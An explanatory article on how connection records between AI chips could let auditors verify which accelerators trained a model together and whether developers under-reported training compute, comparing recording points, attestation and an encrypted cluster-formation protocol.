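# Recording chip-to-chip communication to establish which AI chips form a cluster, and how large it is

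## How AI chips are joined into clusters, and why an auditor would ask which chips communicated

AI companies train their largest models on thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators or AI chips. These chips have to exchange data throughout training because each one holds only part of the model or processes only part of the training data. Under some AI governance proposals, the chips or the network equipment beside them would keep connection records, which are log entries stating which chips exchanged data with each other. An auditor would use these records to work out which chips had trained a model together. The complete scheme is still a proposal, but data-centre operators already log some of the same traffic to find out why training runs slow down.

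### The problem of selective reporting

Such evidence matters because some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, and therefore classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that the provider supplies both the compute estimate and the method behind it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 also relied on the developer's own figure. It required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President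 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Hardware could provide a check on that number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters in AI chips that would count clock cycles or other indicators of activity and sign the readings cryptographically. But each meter would cover only one chip, and the rule applies to a model, which may be trained on thousands of them. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips over 54 days, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, so one chip could do at most about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations in that time, less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold. All the chips together could do up to 7.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

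Suppose a developer carried out a run of this size but handed over meter readings from only 2,000 chips, leaving out the other 14,384. The readings would all be genuine, but they would add up to at most 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. They argue that an auditor can treat a set of measurements as complete only after establishing how the training cluster was configured and which devices it included.

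The contents of a chip's memory also do not show which other chips were in its cluster, or how many there were. A large model has too many weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit on one chip, so developers split them into shards and place one on each chip. A shard does not reveal how many others there are. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of their shard, and that the developer then provide a full account of the training run that matches the fingerprints. Shavit left open how an inspector could later confirm how a data centre had wired its chips together.

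Asking the owner of the data centre may not help much. On the commercial training platforms that Jiang and colleagues describe, the provider can tell which machines a customer has rented, but customers keep the details of their jobs private, including how many machines each job uses. (A job here means one computation, such as a training run, that one or more chips carry out together.)

Another way to look for omitted work is compute accounting, in which a data-centre operator adds up the declared and verified uses of its chips and compares the total with the chips' full capacity. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden run, the operator is cleared of having done one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this is difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have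 taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another approach, in which a secure processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. An auditor could follow the receipts back to the untrained model and add them up, provided the tracking was detailed enough to avoid counting the same work twice.

Connection records from the chips a developer reported would expose the omission of others. If a reported chip exchanged data with an unreported one for two months, the reported chip's log would list a peer (the other accelerator in an exchange) that is missing from the declaration.

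### Provers, verifiers and attestation

Writers on this subject call the party whose chips are examined the prover and the party examining them the verifier. The prover might be a company and the verifier its own government, or both might be states bound by a treaty. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. Selective reporting suits such a prover well, since nothing in the report is false.

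*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the verifier's work into checking that declared uses of AI compute are compliant and checking that there are no large undeclared uses, whether on known or hidden clusters. Connection records are mostly relevant to undeclared use of known clusters. A hidden data centre whose chips never communicate with a declared chip would leave no entry in any log the verifier receives.

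For a log to count as evidence, an auditor needs some assurance that it came from the chip in question and that the chip was running the right software. The usual tool is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. *RFC 9334*, a document from the internet standards body IETF, describes the general pattern: a device produces evidence about itself, a verifier (which could be an auditor's server) appraises the evidence, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, an AI chip would generate a pair of keys, keep the private key secret and use it to sign its measurements. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm where the measurements came from.

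Such a scheme is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a policy tool built on functions embedded in the hardware used to develop or run AI. That hardware can include network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and in some cases a firmware update to existing equipment may be enough. But ordinary attestation covers only the device that signs, so valid signatures from 2,000 chips establish facts about those chips but not whether the cluster contained others.

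### Three levels of connection

The fastest connections, called scale-up links, join chips within a server or rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, joins 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator) in the company's current rack system, Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA gives NVLink's speed as 3 terabytes per second for each GPU, or 216 for the rack. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reports that NVIDIA lowered the specification in autumn 2026. The earlier figures, which some older pages still carry, were 3.6 and 260 terabytes per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. An auditor comparing recorded traffic with what a link can carry would need the revised figures.

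The scale-out network joins servers and racks within a data centre. It runs on InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers, or on Ethernet, often with remote direct memory access, which lets a network card write directly to another machine's memory without using that machine's main processor. Each GPU in the Vera Rubin rack has 0.45 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth, counting both directions, which is a little under a sixth of its NVLink bandwidth.

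*MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), a study of congestion in shared GPU clusters, describes the usual layout, in which the servers in a rack connect to a switch at the top of the rack, and that switch connects to a layer of "spine" switches that link the racks. To save money, many operators give the connections to the spine less capacity than the servers below them could fill. The study simulated clusters whose servers could send four or sixteen times as much data as those connections could carry. Two chips in the same rack may therefore communicate much faster than two chips at opposite ends of the hall.

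Links between sites form the third level. Their capacity depends on how much optical fibre an operator has laid or leased, so there is no standard figure to compare with NVLink's. Distance also adds delay, since light in fibre takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. O'Gara and colleagues note that the chips that train a model usually sit in one data centre or campus, but developers have a strong interest in combining smaller clusters in different places. Training methods in which groups of chips synchronise only occasionally make this easier.

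A cluster can be defined by its wiring, by permission, or by traffic. Baker and colleagues use wiring, defining a compute cluster as an interconnected collection of AI servers and their support equipment. Defined by permission, a cluster is the set of chips that some control allows to exchange data. Defined by traffic, it is the set of chips that actually exchanged data. These sets can differ a great deal. In the clusters that Zabreyko and colleagues study, many customers share one network, so chips that could exchange data may never do so.

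### What the chips exchange during training

Developers divide the work of training among chips in several ways, usually combining them, and each way produces its own kind of traffic.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model work on different batches of training data. Each copy calculates a gradient, a long list of numbers that specify how its weights should change. The copies' weights would diverge if each applied only its own gradient, so the copies combine their gradients at the end of every training step. They do this with an operation called all-reduce, which adds the lists together entry by entry and gives every copy the total.

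A common way to do an all-reduce is to arrange the chips in a ring. With four chips, each chip cuts its gradient into four pieces. In the first round, each chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, every chip holds one piece that contains the contributions of all four chips. Three more rounds pass these finished pieces around the ring until every chip has all four. Each chip has then sent six pieces, or one and a half times the size of its gradient.

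This arrangement makes it hard to judge the size of a run from a single chip. In the ring, a chip sends to one neighbour and receives from another, so its log would show two peers for that operation whether the ring had ten members or ten thousand. The amount of data it sends is little more help, since it rises only from one and a half times the size of the gradient with four chips to just under twice with ten thousand.

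Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of a model's layers on different chips and divides each batch into micro-batches. For each micro-batch, a chip sends its intermediate results to the next chip in the pipeline and later sends gradients back to the previous one. These exchanges are frequent but small.

Tensor parallelism splits the individual calculations inside a layer across chips, so the chips have to combine partial results many times in each step. This creates so much traffic that developers typically keep it within one machine.

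Expert parallelism spreads the many sub-networks ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model across different chips. The model uses only a few experts for each token, or fragment of text, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. The destinations change from token to token, so any chip in the group may need to reach any other. NVIDIA describes this all-to-all communication as a critical requirement for running the model DeepSeek-R1 at scale.

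Zabreyko and colleagues report the traffic volumes for one training step of two models on 128 GPUs. Neither is a mixture-of-experts model, so the volumes include no expert traffic.

| Kind of parallelism | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B | Enters the scale-out network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB | No |
| Data | 840 GB | 2.1 TB | Yes |
| Pipeline | 48 GB | 72 GB | Yes |

About 97 per cent of the data in both cases never leaves the server. Recording equipment on the scale-out network would miss nearly all of the bytes, but it would still show that the servers were working together, because the data-parallel and pipeline traffic has to cross between them. Racks like the NVL72, where NVLink reaches 72 chips, can keep even more of the traffic off that network. A small enough job could fit inside one rack and send no chip-to-chip traffic over the scale-out network.

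### Which chips, how many, and on how many jobs

An auditor has to combine partial logs from many devices to describe a whole run. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, and a chip in a ring exchanges data with its neighbours.

An auditor would first establish which chips took part. They could then compare the chips' identities with the developer's declaration and follow up on any chip that appears in the logs but not in the declaration.

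The auditor also wants to know how many chips there were. Multiplying that number by the chips' top speed and the length of the run gives an upper limit on the compute that could have gone into the model. The limit can be well above the compute actually used, since chips rarely run at full speed for weeks, but the developer cannot lower it by withholding meter readings.

A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so an auditor would still need to know how many jobs the chips were working on. Over 54 days, 16,384 H100s could train one model that far exceeds the EU threshold. Divided into sixteen groups of 1,024, the same chips could instead train sixteen unrelated models in that time, each using at most 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold.

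## What a connection record contains and where it could be made

A connection record is a log entry stating which peer a chip exchanged data with, over which kind of link, when and how much. There is no standard format for such records yet, but an auditor would probably need seven fields:

| Field | Contents | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | Unique number of the chip that the record belongs to | 16 |
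| Peer identity | Unique number of the chip at the other end | 16 |
| Link type | Scale-up link, scale-out network or link between sites | 1 |
| Time window | Start and length of the period | 12 |
| Bytes sent | Total sent to the peer in that period | 8 |
| Bytes received | Total received from the peer in that period | 8 |
| Signature | Cryptographic proof of which device made the record | 64, shared by a batch of entries |

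The first six fields take up 61 bytes, so an entry of 64 bytes would have a little room to spare.

The identity fields need a number that stays with a chip for its whole life. Network addresses and rack positions would be poor choices because operators reassign addresses and technicians replace broken chips. NVIDIA's GPUs already report a serial number and a UUID, a 16-byte number meant to be different for every device. Both appear in NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, which lists the readings available through the company's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). But anyone can copy a number, so a peer would also have to prove cryptographically that the identity is its own.

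The length of the time window affects what an auditor can learn. If a chip works on one job in the morning and another in the afternoon, daily records would mix the peers from both jobs, while hourly records would show the change.

Separate totals for bytes sent and received show the direction of traffic, so an auditor could follow a ring from chip to chip. The link type lets the auditor check whether the link could have carried the recorded amount of data in the time available.

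These records would take up little space. If each of 100,000 chips exchanged data with 40 peers and made one entry per peer per hour, they would produce 96 million entries a day, or about 6 gigabytes. If each chip signed each hour's entries as one batch, the signatures would add about 150 megabytes a day. For the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 405B, the same assumptions give about 1 gigabyte a day. Chips that train a mixture-of-experts model may have many more peers, but even with 1,000 peers each, 100,000 chips would produce only about 150 gigabytes a day.

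### Traffic counters and content logs

A traffic counter measures how much data passes through a link but does not identify the chip at the other end. DCGM, for example, can report the total bytes a GPU has sent and received over NVLink, for the whole GPU and for each link. These totals cannot distinguish one cluster of 2,000 chips from two separate clusters of 1,000. In a ring all-reduce, each chip sends almost the same amount of data in either case.

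A content log stores the data itself. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, devices that would copy the data passing between chips or servers. A verifier could then re-run parts of the computation and compare the results with the developer's declaration. They estimate that a tap storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, and conclude that taps would have to take random samples or process the data as it arrives. The connection records of all 100,000 chips in the example above would take more than five months to fill the same drive.

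Content logs can also contain model weights and training data, which developers want to keep secret. Connection records contain neither, but a competitor could still use the communication patterns in them to learn how a developer had divided up a model. O'Gara and colleagues note that different forms of parallelism produce different patterns, which a verifier could use to classify a workload.

Another option is to keep only a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared workloads match the hashes. Because the gateway would sit at the data centre's connection to the outside world, it would not record which chips inside communicated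 with each other.

### The proposal for verifiable cluster configuration

Verifiable cluster configuration, described by O'Gara and colleagues, is the closest published proposal to a log of peers. It is one of four mechanisms in their report, which came out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It is meant to give auditors a better view of how many accelerators a training run used, or to let developers make verifiable claims about the number.

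Under one version of the proposal, every AI chip would have a secure cryptographic identity, and chips would check each other's identities before exchanging data. These checks would supply the two identity fields of a connection record. O'Gara and colleagues include the checks mainly to limit how many other chips each chip may communicate with. To enforce that limit, a chip would have to keep track of its peers, so it would already hold some of the information needed for a log.

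They do not say whether the log would record amounts of data or times, how long a chip would keep the entries, or how an auditor would collect them. Their research questions include whether to use management software, network switches or the chips themselves, and how to identify different kinds of device securely. They also ask how to combine checks on individual devices into a system that can verify the total number of connected chips.

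O'Gara and colleagues also point out that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail fairly often. A fixed list of members would soon be out of date. A log of peers could handle replacements more easily, since a new chip would appear in its neighbours' records as soon as it started exchanging data.

Baker and colleagues suggest a list of members for a related purpose. A prover could mix chips that run the required logging software with chips that do not, so that the second group can exchange data without recording it. As one defence, the central processor (CPU) managing the cluster would track the chips' identities and include them in a signed certificate describing the workload, so that a reader could notice an unauthorised addition or omission. Alternatively, each chip could require its peers to present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that they run the required software.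 Both methods address membership, but neither measures how much data any two chips exchanged.

### Comparing the recording points

Data may pass through several devices on its way from one chip to another, and each of them has different information about the exchange.

| Recording point | Information about peers | Main gap | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Device at the other end of each NVLink | Final destination of data sent through a network card | Chip maker signs the firmware; operator has the chip |
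| NVLink switch | GPUs attached to its ports | Traffic outside the NVLink network | NVIDIA designs it; operator configures it |
| Network card or data processing unit | Network address of the other machine's card | Traffic that stays on NVLink | Data-centre operator |
| Ethernet or InfiniBand switch | Network addresses at both ends | Traffic inside servers, and traffic on other routes | Data-centre operator |
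| Management software | Members of each communication group | Traffic that bypasses the software | Operator or customer running the job |

### The accelerator

Recording on the chip would give the best coverage, because all the data a chip sends or receives passes through it. The record would include traffic inside servers, which can far exceed the traffic between them.

The difficulty is finding out where the data goes. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* describes functions that return the type of device at the other end of an NVLink and its PCI address, which gives its position within the machine. In servers that link GPUs directly, an operator could combine this address with the link's byte counter to get most of a connection record. But the device may also be a switch, one of the types listed in NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2021). In a rack like the NVL72, where GPUs communicate through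 switches, the lookup would return the switch, and the counter would total the traffic for every GPU beyond it.

A similar problem arises on the scale-out network. With remote direct memory access, a network card can fetch data straight from a GPU's memory and send it to another machine. The GPU's hardware handles the card's read request but usually has no part in choosing the destination. The software that sets up the transfer has the destination and could pass it to the GPU. If the chips encrypted their traffic, they could instead identify their peers when exchanging keys.

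*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists four ways to add new functions to an accelerator. Manufacturers could build them into new chips, technicians could attach extra hardware to existing chips, or developers could change either the firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device) or the ordinary software that manages it. The paper covers a broader system, in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors each chip's activity and checks it against rules, but the same four options apply to a peer log.

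Building the functions into the chip offers the best security and access to data, but it is slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to all leading designs. Developers would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using the previous generation of chips for their most advanced models.

A firmware update would be much faster. Many devices use secure boot, which checks at startup that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, so an operator cannot simply install a version that leaves out the log. But the verifier would need the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne also describe attacks that defeat secure boot by disturbing a chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that it accepts firmware it should reject.

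Baker and colleagues are also doubtful about the security features in current chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for protecting data and verifying software. They add that leading AI chips lack a separate area used only for security functions, which would be simpler to protect. If a flaw is in the hardware, replacing the chips may be the only remedy.

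Extra hardware avoids relying on the accelerator's own security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, with access to all the data going in and out. A processor in that position could also keep connection records. It would be able to authenticate itself to other chips' guarantee processors, so a verifier could combine claims from many devices. But Baker and colleagues think intercepting individual chips' links would be very difficult, since NVLink is proprietary and carries terabytes per second.

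### The NVLink switch

Each NVLink switch handles traffic from many GPUs, so recording at the switches requires equipping fewer devices than recording at every GPU. DCGM can already report how much data passes through each switch port, and the type, PCI address and UUID of the device attached to that port. An operator can therefore tell how much data each GPU sent and received in total.

The port totals do not show which GPUs exchanged data with each other. If four GPUs each send and receive 10 gigabytes through a switch, the totals are the same whether the GPUs form a single ring or two pairs working on separate jobs.

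A switch has to direct each packet to the right port, so its hardware could in principle keep a separate traffic total for each pair of sender and receiver. A rack of 72 GPUs would need 5,112 totals, counting each direction separately. At 64 bytes each, one set would occupy about 330 kilobytes.

NVIDIA also gives each GPU identifiers for its NVLink network. These include the UUID of a "cluster" and numbers for "cliques" within it, which are groups of GPUs allowed to communicate over NVLink. The current data format, documented in NVIDIA's *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v4_t*, has room for up to 64 clique entries per GPU. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack can communicate by default, but an administrator can divide them into separate partitions. Because the identifiers only show which GPUs are allowed to communicate, two GPUs with matching identifiers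 may never have exchanged any data.

Neither the identifiers nor the switches can show how many racks worked together, because traffic between separate NVLink networks travels over the scale-out network.

### Network cards and network switches

O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices. This limit applies to the layout of the network. A card cannot tell from its own cable how many other machines there are. But every packet it sends must carry a destination address, so the card does have information about the machines it exchanges data with.

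Some existing logs include these addresses. Google Cloud's *Collect and understand NCCL/gIB logs*, a guide to finding faults in AI clusters, shows an example error message containing the addresses of both the local network card and the intended peer. NVIDIA's NetInspector tool records individual transfers over the scale-out network, including the address of the peer and the size of the pieces of data. This covers most of what a connection record needs, apart from the signature and a permanent identity for each chip.

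To match network addresses to chips, an auditor would need a table of the addresses assigned to each network card in each machine, and would need to know when the addresses had changed. Google's guide explains how to print this table for a machine. The addresses in the guide's example belong to a range reserved for private networks, so machines on other networks can use the same ones.

A network card can also carry data from more than one GPU. Google's sample configuration has eight GPUs and eight network interfaces for them, which suggests one interface per GPU, but a GPU can pass data over NVLink to another GPU in the same server, which then sends it out through its own card. An auditor who assumed that each card carried only its own GPU's data would attribute that exchange to the right server but the wrong GPU.

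Network cards are easier to replace than accelerators. Baker and colleagues note that the equipment between servers carries around 100 gigabytes per second, and that it has more open specifications and more interchangeable parts than NVLink. Petrie and Aarne suggest that outside companies might be able to build a modified network card that also acts as the guarantee processor. In their preferred design, this card would access the accelerator's data directly, so the verifier would not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

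A data processing unit is a network card with its own processor, which can run software independently of the server's main processor. Cloud providers often keep control of these cards while their customers control the rest of the machine. This could stop a customer from altering connection records made on the card, but the provider could still alter them. Some providers also design the cards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions custom cards that Amazon was developing to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

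Ethernet and InfiniBand switches handle the same packets after they leave the servers. Many Ethernet switches can already produce flow records, which list an exchange's source and destination addresses, size and timing. They often build these records from a small sample of packets to reduce processing. Such a sample would almost certainly include the heavy traffic of a long training run, but it could miss brief exchanges.

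A single switch handles only part of the network's traffic, and a spine switch carries only data that travels between racks. An auditor would therefore need records from all the top-of-rack switches to cover every exchange between servers. Even these records would omit data that chips exchange inside a server or over a rack's NVLink network.

Switches can also take part in the calculation. With SHARP, a technology that NVIDIA's communication software supports, chips send their gradients to network switches, which add them up. The packets may therefore be addressed to a switch instead of another chip. A log that accepts only chips as peers could not record this correctly. It would need an entry for the switch and a list of the chips whose data the switch combined.

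### Management software

The most detailed information available today comes from the software that organises communication between chips. On NVIDIA GPUs this is usually the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL), which carries out operations such as all-reduce. A training program arranges its GPUs into groups called communicators and gives each member a number, or rank. NCCL therefore needs each group's membership before any data moves.

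NVIDIA's NCCL Inspector is a logging tool for engineers investigating why communication is slow. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* gives a sample entry from a chip with rank 2 in a group of eight, all in one server. The group performed an all-reduce on about 17 gigabytes of data in 62 milliseconds. The entry also gives the server's name, the time and an identifier for the communicator.

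Each Inspector entry includes the size of the whole group. This is an important advantage over a plain list of peers, which for a ring would contain only the chip's two neighbours.

The group may still be much smaller than the job. NVIDIA's *RAS*, the documentation for a fault-finding system built into NCCL, includes an example of a job with 32 GPUs in four servers, divided into eight communicators that each contain one GPU from every server. An Inspector entry from one of these groups would give a size of four, and an auditor would have to combine it with information about the other groups to arrive at 32.

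The RAS system can do some of this combining itself. Each process in a job runs a small monitoring thread, and these threads exchange information over a separate network connection. An engineer can query one thread to get a summary of the whole job. More detailed output lists the members of each communicator by server address, process number and GPU number. NVIDIA introduced the system in NCCL 2.24 and has enabled it by default since then.

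The output can include members that do not respond. In one of NVIDIA's examples, one of a communicator's two members has stopped responding, but the report still gives that member's server address and GPU number. If a developer handed over reports from only some of its machines, those reports might therefore still list the others. But each report describes the job at the time of the query, so somebody would have to collect and store reports throughout the run.

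AMD has adapted the Inspector for RCCL, its own version of the library. AMD's *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin* explains that when one chip sends data directly to another, the log includes the peer's rank. For an operation involving a whole group, the log includes only the group's size and the chip's own rank.

Both tools make an entry for each operation, which takes much more space than storing hourly totals. AMD puts each entry at 200 to 500 bytes. If each of 100,000 chips carried out ten operations a second, the logs would grow by 17 to 43 terabytes a day. An operator could reduce this by adding up the traffic for each peer before storing it. NVIDIA says the software for its Spectrum-X Ethernet network already uses the number of peers and the traffic for each one to decide how to spread data over several network cards.

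Operators can also connect the logs to particular chips and jobs. According to NVIDIA, NCCL Inspector can write its measurements to files named after the GPU's UUID, with labels for the server, the number of ranks and the job number from the Slurm scheduler. These labels can help an auditor separate one job from another, but the operator or its customer decides what counts as a job in the scheduler.

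UFM (Unified Fabric Manager), NVIDIA's software for managing InfiniBand networks, covers the whole network, so it can give an operator information about the cluster's wiring that no single card has. O'Gara and colleagues name UFM, NCCL and DCGM as examples of management software that already provides rich information about how a cluster is set up. They suggest that using such software may be the easiest solution when the operator cooperates.

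### Why an operator's own logs are weak evidence against it

An operator that wants to hide part of a training run could turn the logs off. AMD's Inspector runs only if the user enables it, and the cloud provider Nebius lets customers turn on NVIDIA's version for specific jobs. Since NCCL 2.31, a single command can stop all such profiling across a job without restarting it.

The settings can leave gaps even when the logs are on. By default, AMD's tool ignores operations involving fewer than 8,192 bytes, and users can raise this limit to save disk space. They can also choose to record only operations involving a whole group, which would omit direct exchanges between two chips. These options have good engineering reasons, so an auditor could not treat a gap as proof of cheating.

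Operators could also change the logs afterwards. The Inspector tools write ordinary text files to a directory that the user chooses, and their documented formats include no cryptographic signature. Someone could delete the entries for 14,000 chips, or change the number of ranks from 16,384 to 2,000, and the file itself would contain no sign of the edit. Signing the finished file would not help if the operator held the key.

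A developer could also avoid the logging software altogether. NCCL's source code is public, so they could remove the logging functions or write a different program to move the data. Enforcing a requirement to use a certain version would need a way to check which software was running. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can provide evidence about the code it runs. Petrie and Aarne mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using these environments to develop credible records of how a model was trained.

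O'Gara and colleagues similarly question whether a regulator could require management software without leaving easy ways to tamper with it or get around it. They add that a single mandatory program might not work everywhere, because data centres use different network layouts and equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools.

The value of a log therefore depends on who is being audited. If a cloud customer is the prover, it may control the NCCL logs but not the provider's network switches, so an auditor can compare the logs with the switches' records. This works only if the provider has no interest in helping the customer deceive the auditor, and it offers no protection when one company is both customer and provider. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres on AI chips it designs, so an auditor could not get an independent log from a separate cloud provider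 or chip maker.

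## Proving which chip is at the other end of a link

Even an unaltered log can identify the wrong chip. Most network logs that operators keep today identify a peer by its network address, which only tells the network where to deliver data. If a developer unplugged a declared server and gave its address to an undeclared one, the switch logs would look the same as before. The sender of a packet also fills in the source address, so a machine can send data under another machine's address unless the network checks for this.

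A serial number can't reliably identify a chip, because anyone can copy it. The chip needs a secret that it can prove it has without revealing it.

### Device keys, certificates and challenges

A chip usually proves its identity by signing its measurements with a secret private key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine. A chip can instead derive its key from tiny random differences in its circuits, so it does not have to store the key permanently. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with a microscopic probe might still read such a key while the chip is using it.

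The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that a certain public key belongs to the chip with a certain serial number, because the key alone does not show which chip it belongs to. Other chips can check the certificate if they already have the manufacturer's public key.

Suppose chip A wants to check the identity of chip B. B sends its certificate, and A verifies the manufacturer's signature. A then sends B a new random number. B signs the number with its private key, and A checks the result against the public key in the certificate. An impostor might have a copy of B's certificate but could not sign the number without B's private key. Replaying one of B's earlier answers would not help either, because each challenge uses a different number. B can then challenge A in the same way.

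This proves that chip B answered the challenge, but data that arrives a minute later could still come from another device. The chips therefore agree on a session key, a temporary secret that protects the data they exchange. They can use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which each chip picks a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each chip combines the value it receives with its own secret number, and both get the same key. An eavesdropper who has both values cannot feasibly calculate the key. If the chips also sign the values they send, nobody between them can substitute different ones.

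Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how a session key then protects each message. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, which encrypts the data and adds a tag calculated from the data and the key. If someone changes the data on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Both sides also count the messages and include the count in the calculation, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check.

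Chip makers can use an existing standard for these exchanges, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) from the industry body DMTF. It defines messages for requesting a certificate, issuing a challenge, obtaining signed measurements of a device's firmware and agreeing on session keys. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the server's main processor, uses SPDM to set up a secure session with a GPU in confidential mode. An auditor interested in clusters would instead want two GPUs to identify each other.

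Proving which chip is at the other end of a link depends on each private key existing in only one chip. If a developer could copy one chip's key into a hundred others, all 101 would have the same identity in the connection records, and an auditor would count them as one chip. To make copying harder, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an enclosure that wipes the key if anyone tries to open it. The manufacturer also has to be honest, since it could load the same key into several chips or certify a key that belongs to no chip.

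### The encrypted cluster formation protocol

Petrie and Aarne outline a way to set up encrypted links across a whole cluster. In their design, each accelerator's guarantee processor controls the encryption of data going in and out. The protocol has seven steps. Suppose chip A needs to send data to chips B and C.

1. The operator (presumably) declares which chips may send data to which others, using a unique identity for each. The declaration lists each direction separately, so permission for A to send to B does not let B send to A.
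2. Each guarantee processor uses the declaration to list the chips that its own chip will send to. A's list contains B and C.
3. The guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the chips on its list. It either requests them from an external body, which has to approve the list, or looks them up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
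5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it. A therefore sends one encrypted copy to B and another to C.
6. B and C recover A's session key with their private keys. They can also check that A has approval to communicate with them.
7. B and C load A's session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

From then on the chips use only their session keys, because encryption with a shared key is much faster than public-key cryptography.

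These steps give better evidence about the recipients than about the sender. Only a chip with B's private key can recover the session key meant for B. But the outline does not have A sign that session key. B's public key is not secret, so an impostor could use it to send B a different session key and claim to be A. If the impostor also had a copy of A's approval, the check in step 6 might not expose the impostor. A complete design would probably need A to sign the encrypted key together with a fresh random number from B, as in the challenge described earlier.

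Another weakness, which Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, is that A uses the same session key for all its recipients. They chose this because AI chips often send the same data to many others, and with a single key A needs to encrypt it only once. But B and C then both have A's key. An attacker who gained control of C could read what A sends to B and send B forged data that appears to come from A. B's connection record would then list an exchange with A that was really with C.

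Using a separate key for each pair of chips would prevent this. It would add no overhead in a ring all-reduce, since each chip sends to only one neighbour. In an NVL72 rack, a GPU that sends the same data to all 71 others would need 71 keys, totalling only about 2.3 kilobytes. However, it would have to encrypt the data 71 times, and a switch could no longer copy one encrypted packet to every recipient.

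Petrie and Aarne suggest a less demanding remedy, in which A occasionally uses its private key to sign a hash of what it has sent so far. B could check this against the data it received, and any forged data from C would cause a mismatch. B would discover the forgery only after accepting the data, but this is less of a problem for an auditor who reads the records weeks later. The protocol would also have to allow for packets that the network drops, since these would cause mismatches too.

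### Asking for approval or using a local table

The choice in step 3 determines whether the protocol leaves a record outside the data centre. In the approval version, each guarantee processor sends its list of recipients to an external governance system. The system returns the recipients' public keys and a certificate of approval, which can include limits on bandwidth or time. The chips need those keys to set up their links, so the developer would have to disclose the cluster's configuration before starting work, and an auditor could count the chips from the requests.

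The requests would show which chips had permission to communicate, but not which ones actually communicated. If an operator were given permission for 16,384 chips to communicate freely, the governance system would record about 268 million approved connections, counting each direction separately. The record would be the same whether the operator used all the chips for one training run or divided them among sixteen unrelated jobs. Operators would have an innocent reason to ask for broad permission, since it would let them reassign chips without applying again.

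Replacement chips would also need quick approval. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 405B had 466 interruptions, or nearly nine a day, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. Not every fault requires a new chip, but each replacement would change the list of permitted connections. If approval took an hour, one replacement could leave thousands of chips idle for that time. A state might also object to letting a foreign or international body halt its training runs by withholding approval.

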